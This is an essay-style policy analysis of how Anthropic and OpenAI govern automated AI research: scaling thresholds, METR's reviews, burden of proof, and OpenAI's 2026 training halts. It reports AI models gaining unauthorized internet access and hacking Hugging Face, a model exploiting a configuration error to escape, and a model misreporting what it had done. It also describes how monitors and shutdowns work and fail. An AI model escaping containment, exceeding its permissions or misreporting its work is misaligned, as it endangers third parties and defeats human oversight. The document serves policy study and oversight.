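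RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) said that releasing imperfect cars early might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a bad crash could turn the public against the industry. The Uber death and the Cruise collision later badly damaged the companies involved, yet Waymo went on expanding. This outcome doesn't show that early release was right, since the hidden fault might have been in Waymo's cars instead.

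The approvals did not distinguish between the two companies either, because the CPUC accepted both on the same day. The difference appeared only after they had driven more, which suggests that for driverless cars the default mattered less than accurate reporting and the power to stop a company quickly. California held that power more securely because companies there needed permits they could lose, whereas Arizona's governor acted against Uber after a death. California's permits therefore did more to give the state control than to inform it, and they slowed deployment.

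AI developers could copy these stages. An agent might first launch training runs with a researcher approving each one, then run small jobs unreviewed, and then larger ones, with permission at each stage depending on its record in the last. But this would be harder with AI agents than with cars. Waymo's fleet drives millions of roughly comparable miles every week, and police records show how often people crash over the same distance. Large training runs are too few and too varied for the 3/n rule. Nobody records how often human researchers make a dangerous mistake in choosing a model's training data, so a regulator would also have no human rate to compare the agents with.

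## Anthropic's policy on automated AI research and METR's reviews of its evidence

A company that wants AI agents to do more of its research doesn't need any agency's approval, whereas a company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs approval from two state agencies. For automated research, the closest thing to a permit is a rule the company writes for itself. Anthropic published such a rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has rewritten it several times. Anthropic drafts the rule, supplies the evidence and decides whether the evidence is good enough. METR has reviewed some of that evidence, and its reviews show how a developer's case for automated research holds up to outside scrutiny.

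### From a pledge to pause to a published estimate

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each level listed worrying abilities and the safeguards that a model with them needed. Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. The burden of proof was on the company because it could continue only while the safeguards were in place.

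In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models' ability to do AI research, and in spring 2025 it split this into two. A model crossed the lower threshold if it could fully do the job of a junior researcher working remotely at Anthropic. The company then had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with aims their developers did not intend and explained how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. A model crossed the higher threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic then had to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

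This version of the policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic in two ways. If tests could not show that a model was below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. Once a model had crossed a threshold, the company had to show that the risk was acceptable. The rule was strict, but Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decided whether the company had met it, and they were sympathetic judges.

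In 2025, before it needed to make an affirmative case, Anthropic released a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models, written "as practice" for later obligations under its policy. It judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the outside check, and its reviewers saw unredacted drafts.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. It argued that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. It would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In June, Tom's Hardware reported that the company said it would slow down only if rivals at the frontier verifiably did the same.

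Two documents replaced the pledge. In a Risk Report, published every few months, Anthropic estimates how dangerous its models are and gives its reasons. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets itself goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal of building a method for finding holes in its safeguards against biological weapons that matched the efforts of hundreds of outside testers. The company had "moderate confidence" of doing this by January 2027, and finished ahead of schedule in October 2026. But a goal is weaker than a condition, since Anthropic could have missed it and gone on training models.

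The July 2026 version of the policy set the threshold at doubled progress with AI automation as a plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that by the time Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to have made its models hard to steal even for the best-resourced hackers and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. Crossing the threshold does not require the company to stop development.

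| Version | Threshold for automated research | If the evidence is inconclusive | After crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None of its own, only general safety levels | Training waits if safeguards are missing | Pause until safeguards catch up |
| 2024–25 | A model could replace a junior researcher, or double the pace of progress | Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed | Affirmative case on misalignment, stronger security |
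| February 2026 | AI automates or dramatically speeds up research in key fields | Anthropic publishes its best estimate and continues | Explain the risk, and delay only with a clear lead |
| July 2026 | Progress at twice the earlier pace, with AI a plausible cause | Anthropic publishes its best estimate and continues | Have planned security and monitoring in place |

Under its policy since February 2026, Anthropic must still produce evidence, but weak evidence no longer means that the decision goes against it. An outsider who thinks the evidence is poor can say so publicly but can't delay anything. The argument about rivals is a serious reason for this change, because a pause by one careful company might not reduce the danger at all. But it doesn't explain why the company should also stop treating doubtful cases as threshold crossings. Treating them that way can mean stronger security and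 closer monitoring, which would slow the company much less against its rivals than a halt.

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from one of them automating research in any field was very low. It relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its own staff how likely it was that the model could stand in for a researcher. Five first gave an answer other than "unlikely", then lowered their estimates after the company followed up with them.

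The lowest option on the survey form covered every probability under 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was one in a million would have ticked the same box. In the earlier example, where the harm was a thousand times the benefit, the limit on the harm's probability was 0.1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey asked about the model's ability and harm would need further steps. Even so, an answer of "under 50%" could mean any probability from zero to nearly 500 times that limit.

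METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew partly on unpublished Anthropic material. The reviewers criticised the survey's sample size, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. They also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR cited its earlier research on how poorly calibrated such answers are. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster.

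Another objection was to the argument itself and would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had asked whether its models could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research before that point, and that speed-up is also dangerous. The July 2026 threshold meets this objection because it counts speed-ups from partial as well as full automation.

METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but they would probably have disagreed on the company's evidence alone. They agreed because, since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not carry out research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

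Under a default-off rule, a judge limited to the company's file would have refused authorization, because the company had the burden of proof and its file did not support its claim. A judge who could also read outside evidence would have granted it. Under a default-on rule, the file would hardly have mattered, and the work would have gone ahead because nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

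The refusal would have been a mistake, since the model does seem to have been safe in this respect. But Anthropic would have needed only a few weeks' work to ask more people, offer finer options and correct the miscount. It had already planned some changes to the public version by the time METR wrote an updated review. Similarly, Frances Kelsey told Merrell in each of her letters that its application was incomplete, and the company could try again.

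The evidence that rescued the conclusion has a weakness, however, because it depended partly on public use of Opus 4.6. The absence of reports can count in a model's favour only after release, so it can't support a decision about whether to release. It also never becomes available for models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones that do the most advanced AI research. A default-off rule would therefore have to rest on tests that somebody runs beforehand, as METR did with part of this evidence.

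### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and covers models up to 15 July. Its treatment of misalignment looks much like the old affirmative case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims that a reader can challenge separately. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone unnoticed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

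The case on automated research was weaker. Anthropic called the risk low, but with less conviction than before, because the model passed almost all of its best tests of research tasks, so they could no longer show what the model was unable to do. The remaining evidence was an estimate of how much AI sped up the company's work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic publicly claimed that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

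METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

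Nothing in the public version was false, since the estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of 2, but the result depended on which rule applied. Under the 2024–25 policy, the company had to treat a threshold as crossed if it could not show otherwise, so a private admission that crossing was "plausible" would have been enough. Under the July policy, the company's best guess decided the result, and that guess was below the threshold by a margin far smaller than its uncertainty.

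As a safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management that elects a majority of the company's board, may ask for an external review of a Risk Report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that the Trust had not done so for this one. METR conducted its reviews because Anthropic's management invited it to.

The terms of these invitations varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the misalignment argument in October using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. For the larger study that METR published in November, Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, but METR had won the right to disclose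 any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

### What METR found in eleven weeks

On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and a separate study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. In the review, METR found that the July models posed little risk and that they may already have crossed the early warning threshold. Both findings can be right, because a model can cross an early warning threshold while still posing little risk.

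METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for the study between 12 August and 29 October. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main judgment that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

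The benchmark figure behind this, 1.9 times the earlier rate, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The plot included three models that Anthropic had not released, so evidence from public models alone would have been out of date. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training the three in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

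METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. The timing also fitted AI as the cause, since the slope changed at about the time Claude could first write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but described that number as substantially uncertain.

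If the 80% means 80% of the extra speed, then when progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and AI alone would have brought the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. For AI alone to double the rate, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate. Anthropic's threshold requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, so total progress counts and the threshold is easier to cross. A regulator who instead wrote "doubling caused by AI" would get a different answer from the same data and would also have to prove the 80%.

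Anthropic heavily redacted the report of about 100 pages that METR had submitted. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence it could not discuss. The study was also limited because Anthropic declined some requests for data and METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself.

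### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, has made the best-known criticism of the benchmark result. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. With that jump accounted for, the remaining trend rises only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez calls this a fair point about the scores. According to Brinsa, METR replied that a lasting change looks more plausible than a single jump because the newer unreleased models continue the steeper trend after Mythos, though three more models are limited evidence for this.

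METR got the same 1.4 by comparing Anthropic with models from all developers instead of with its own past. It offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been low, so that part of its recent progress was catching up with rivals. Or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models, so that the comparison understates their capabilities. The policy's threshold refers to Anthropic's own pace, so catch-up progress would count towards it if AI did the work. But catching up is much less alarming than pulling ahead, because a company that is following others can often make the same progress faster.

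The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index measures performance on tasks that are easy to grade, and AI may have improved less at work with no agreed right answer, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

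Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates in informal Slack polls, where people voted by emoji. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the polls needn't contradict a doubling. Suppose that producing a better model takes 100 days, 45 of them spent waiting for training runs and on other work that AI doesn't speed up. If the other 55 days of work go 12 times faster, they take less than five days, and the whole job takes about 50 days, half as long as before.

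People's estimates of their own gains are also doubtful. In a METR (2026) survey, the median estimate was a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions an earlier claim that the Mythos model had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. It argues that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

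Others think the evidence supports a higher estimate. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) cited Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and that condition is a big assumption because agents can easily write long code. Economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to weaken it, but ended up convinced.

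Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, points out that the scores, the part of the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR reported that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, so the sceptics, who cannot see that evidence, are arguing with the weakest part of the case. They are still entitled to doubt a finding that depends on evidence they are not allowed to see. METR itself wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

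### The same figure under opposite burdens

The benchmark result is so close to the threshold that it is a good test of what a burden of proof does. The table shows the outcome of applying three rules to it.

| Rule | Standard | Result with 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic must show that progress is below 2 | 95% confidence | Fails, because the interval reaches 2.8, so the threshold counts as crossed |
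| An objector must show that progress is 2 or more | 95% confidence | Fails, because the interval starts at 1.5, so the threshold counts as not crossed |
| Either side must show that its view is more likely | Better than even | Anthropic wins by 0.1 |

More measurement would not help much. To show with 95% confidence that a rate estimated at 1.9 is below 2, the company would need an upper limit within 0.1 of the estimate. The current limit is 0.9 above it, so the interval would have to be about nine times narrower on that side. Interval width usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take roughly eighty times as much data. The next few models will change the estimate before anyone can collect that much.

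The figures can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, so the decision has to depend on how bad each error would be. Assuming too early that it has crossed would mean paying for security and monitoring some months before they are needed, while assuming too late would leave agents doing research at double speed under safeguards designed for a slower pace. If the second error is ten times as bad, as supposed before, the company should act as though it has crossed once the chance that it has exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. A rough reading of METR's interval puts that chance at around 40%. The clause that Anthropic dropped, which treated doubtful cases as crossings, would have given the better answer here.

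An objector who bore the burden of proof would also have had to rely on the public evidence, because Anthropic had redacted the evidence that apparently pointed towards a crossing. The public evidence does not meet the 95% standard.

### The prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work. Securities law requires a company selling shares to tell investors about the risks, and a misleading prospectus can lead to lawsuits. This duty led to disclosure sooner than the safety policy did.

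National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* records that the company filed publicly on 26 October and amended the filing on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the amendment added text on AI safety. In the amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its review three days later. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models.

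The day before, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. That is right, and it exposes a flaw in testing models one at a time, because each model can fall a little short of the threshold while the company as a whole crosses it. Outsiders learned of the crossing almost four months after the date by which METR thinks it plausible that it had happened. At twice the old pace, that delay is equivalent to nearly eight months of progress at the old pace.

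| Date | Source | What it gave as the pace, or the status of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Less than twice as fast |
| August | Private Risk Report | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| 5 November | METR, benchmarks | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| 5 November | METR, overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | Not met by this model, uncertain |
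| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Threshold met |

The September figure comes from thezvi, who was surprised that so many readers were surprised in November.

Investors also learned why Anthropic might be slow to restrain itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as describing a core business plan of "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the company's computing and infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027. The people who judge whether automated research is safe enough are also responsible for meeting those commitments.

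### What Anthropic did after crossing

The filing of 10 November announced no new safeguards. Rodriguez notes that the company said only that it was evaluating the implications. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, had promised a report "in the coming weeks". According to his post in ETV Bharat, it would contain the company's own analysis of its speed, its position relative to the policy, and new steps on safety and security. The prospectus gave that position on 10 November. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the new steps in an essay on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading.

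According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei announced three measures. Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. It would hold back the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It now barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

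The delay went further than the policy required. The February rewrite required Anthropic to stop only if it had a clear lead, but it put off its most valuable project while competitors kept going. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the decision predated the essay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had told investors in October that it had "recently" put off training a new base model for more than a month. So the delay was not a response to crossing the threshold. Anthropic may have been responding to the threshold's approach, but it has not linked the two.

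Tech Trenches mainly objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, and Anthropic decides when its own security work is good enough. It accepts that something probably did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk gives investors a reason to believe the delay, but no court enforces the Responsible Scaling Policy.

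The 14-day bar is the closest Anthropic has come to a default-off rule since it dropped the pledge. It stops a new model from helping to build the next one for two weeks. As Freedom Bunker describes the rule, the bar then expires automatically, without the company having to show anything. Under the 1938 Act, new medicines could likewise go on sale if the FDA stayed silent for 60 days, and that safeguard worked only when somebody like Kelsey used the time. Two weeks may be enough to run existing tests, but it is hardly enough to discover a kind of misbehaviour for which nobody has a test. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period.

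The exemption for safety work is another weak point, because research on controlling a model often also makes it more capable, and the company decides which projects count as safety work. Training models on human preferences, for example, began as safety research and became a standard way to make them useful.

Amodei's essay also claims that, with the right choices, companies can make the risks of AI "very small", and the whole policy depends on this claim. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The affirmative-case clause of 2024–25 would have required Anthropic to argue for it in writing before its agents went further. Anthropic has since published more about its models' risks than the clause required, and has let METR see much that it keeps from everyone else. But when the estimate reached the threshold in August,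 Anthropic itself decided whether the estimate was above or below it.

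## OpenAI's halts to training in 2026 and the conditions for resuming

Anthropic postponed a training run that had not begun. OpenAI went further in the summer and autumn of 2026, when it twice stopped work already under way and cancelled the release of a new model. Research that would normally have gone ahead unless someone objected now had to meet certain conditions first. OpenAI set those conditions and decided when the research had met them.

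### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas in which a model could do severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two danger levels, High and Critical.

A model is High in self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then apply its High standard of security controls. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other would be making a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equal progress took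 in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The High level for AI self-improvement adds almost nothing in practice, because models rated High in cybersecurity need the same security controls, and OpenAI has been releasing models that it treats as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. OpenAI's rules for internal use are stricter for those models, since they also need safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use, which the self-improvement level does not require.

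The Critical level comes late. OpenAI's example of a generation in four weeks implies that one took about twenty weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could complete three generations, or about 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before meeting the second sign of the Critical level. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of speed, so a company could be well past it and still far from OpenAI's. Agents could therefore go from assisting every researcher to doing nearly all the research without triggering a new condition.

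The framework requires OpenAI to review a significant change that makes its earlier reports on a model out of date, even if the model itself is the same. Letting a tested agent launch training runs might qualify, but the framework's examples are of other changes, such as releasing a model's weights. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases, reviews test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommended safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

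*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company itself certifies where it stands on this threshold. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities, but none tested its ability to improve AI systems. According to the critique, OpenAI has also never defined the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, so nobody can tell in advance what would end a halt.

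OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it promised a revision, but two weeks later it rated a model Critical under the old version, and it does not appear to have published a new one since.

### The summer halts

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading public model at the time.

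According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately stopping its most advanced models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, on its research computers. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This can teach the model to cheat, and it often has access to tools while it learns. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, until smaller runs gave more evidence that its safeguards worked and that the model behaved as intended. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety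 rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, says researchers could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

The requirements, which OpenAI published in outline on 18 August, included stronger isolation for code written by models and a network designed so that one compromised component could not by itself open a path to the internet. For models at least as capable as Sol, automated monitors had to watch all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity, which makes this a small default-off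 rule.

OpenAI treated doubt in the same way when it assessed Astra, the model it was preparing to release. On 7 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company paused any Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, although it had not yet rated the model Critical. Anthropic had dropped a similar rule for doubtful cases six months earlier.

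OpenAI did not give a Critical rating to the models that attacked Hugging Face. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argues that if the attack "doesn't cross the line into Critical", OpenAI needs to explain how the threshold works. The definition of Critical leaves room for disagreement, because it requires a model to find and exploit flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, or to carry out novel attacks from a general instruction. Outsiders who think a model has crossed the line can't make OpenAI treat it as Critical.

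The large run restarted on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and found its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later. The instruction to halt development at the Critical level therefore never stopped all work on the model, because OpenAI had its safeguards ready by the time it made the rating official.

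According to OpenAI's announcement, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. Another test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the July attack and added decoy targets. Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none, but OpenAI did not state the number of tests in the announcement. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 independent tests without an attempt to show that Astra's true rate was below 1%. OpenAI also built the test around a failure it already knew about, and Astra might have recognised it as a test.

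All of this evidence concerned the release of Astra. The large run was meant to train Astra's successors, and OpenAI said only that it had restarted the run after putting the new requirements in place. The public therefore had less evidence about the decision to restart the run, which mattered more for future models.

### Eleven days in September

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of models acting without permission, inventing data or trying to hide mistakes. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that incidents can qualify for publication even if they caused no harm. The reports give outsiders evidence they could not gather themselves, though OpenAI cautioned that the cases did not show how common such behaviour was. OpenAI also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly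 at maximum speed "for much longer".

Four days later, a research model trying to identify the author of a blog post used a configuration error to get limited internet access and question a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitors detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. The network design announced in August was supposed to prevent a single faulty setting from opening a path to the internet, but OpenAI had only begun to implement it.

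OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. To find out whether it could safely restart this work, it set teams of AI agents to attack isolated copies of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their confined environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October.

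The attacks are better evidence than a test that every system passes, because they showed that the method could find real weaknesses. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Difficult routes might remain, and so might routes that the monitors would detect. Detecting an escape helps only if somebody stops the run promptly, which did not happen on 20 September. The case for resuming therefore depended heavily on the repaired shutdown system.

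OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nobody outside the company could have challenged the evidence before training resumed.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine how it monitored agents, and they published a summary on 22 October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, could redact the public summary, and did not have to let the evaluators disclose what it had redacted. METR had better terms in its November study of Anthropic because it could say where the company had made redactions. The evaluators at OpenAI found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected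 its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, so their review could not show whether the September repairs worked.

OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause. Frontier training and most evaluations now run without live internet access, and models practise searching and browsing on a stored collection of web pages instead. The company says the restriction will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not specified those safeguards or published a standard for restoring access.

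### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was also preparing GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model released in September, but cancelled the update's release late that month. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about the decision. Jain said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor because it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

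OpenAI could compare the two models directly by giving them the same tests, and the new one did worse. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last is easy to apply, and it avoids arguments about how much absolute risk is acceptable. But it can be too lenient. A more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves, so the same rate of misbehaviour may mean a higher risk.

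The cancellation is weaker evidence than the training halts that OpenAI is willing to accept a burden of proof. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as a decision in the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel the release as well as a safety one. Cancelling a release also does not by itself stop the company from developing the model further or using it in research, and OpenAI hopes to use the same base model in further reinforcement learning.

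### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a rule that would have applied to the runs it had just paused. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Safety cases, as defined in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), usually concern whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants them earlier because a model can already do harm during training. A model's behaviour also changes during reinforcement learning, so a case that was sound at the start of a run could be out of date halfway through.

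OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical safeguards, which fall under alignment training, containment and monitoring:

- Developers should use both agents and people to check training data, and avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They should track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which the run cannot continue. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training against it could teach the model to disguise its intentions.
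- Before and during a run, developers should attack their own confined environments, using partly trained versions of the model, and test every service the model could reach.
- A live monitor should be able to alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

Several of these measures would have helped on 20 September, especially the automatic pause. But a developer could adopt the whole list and still not know how likely a serious escape was, or whether that likelihood was acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current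 practice if fully implemented.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, and this is their most important gap for AI autonomy. A safety case would cover the model in training but not the agents that wrote the training code, chose the data or launched the run. OpenAI could therefore have a complete safety case for a run that no person had reviewed. The framework it is drafting would need to require separate evidence before letting agents start or change training runs.

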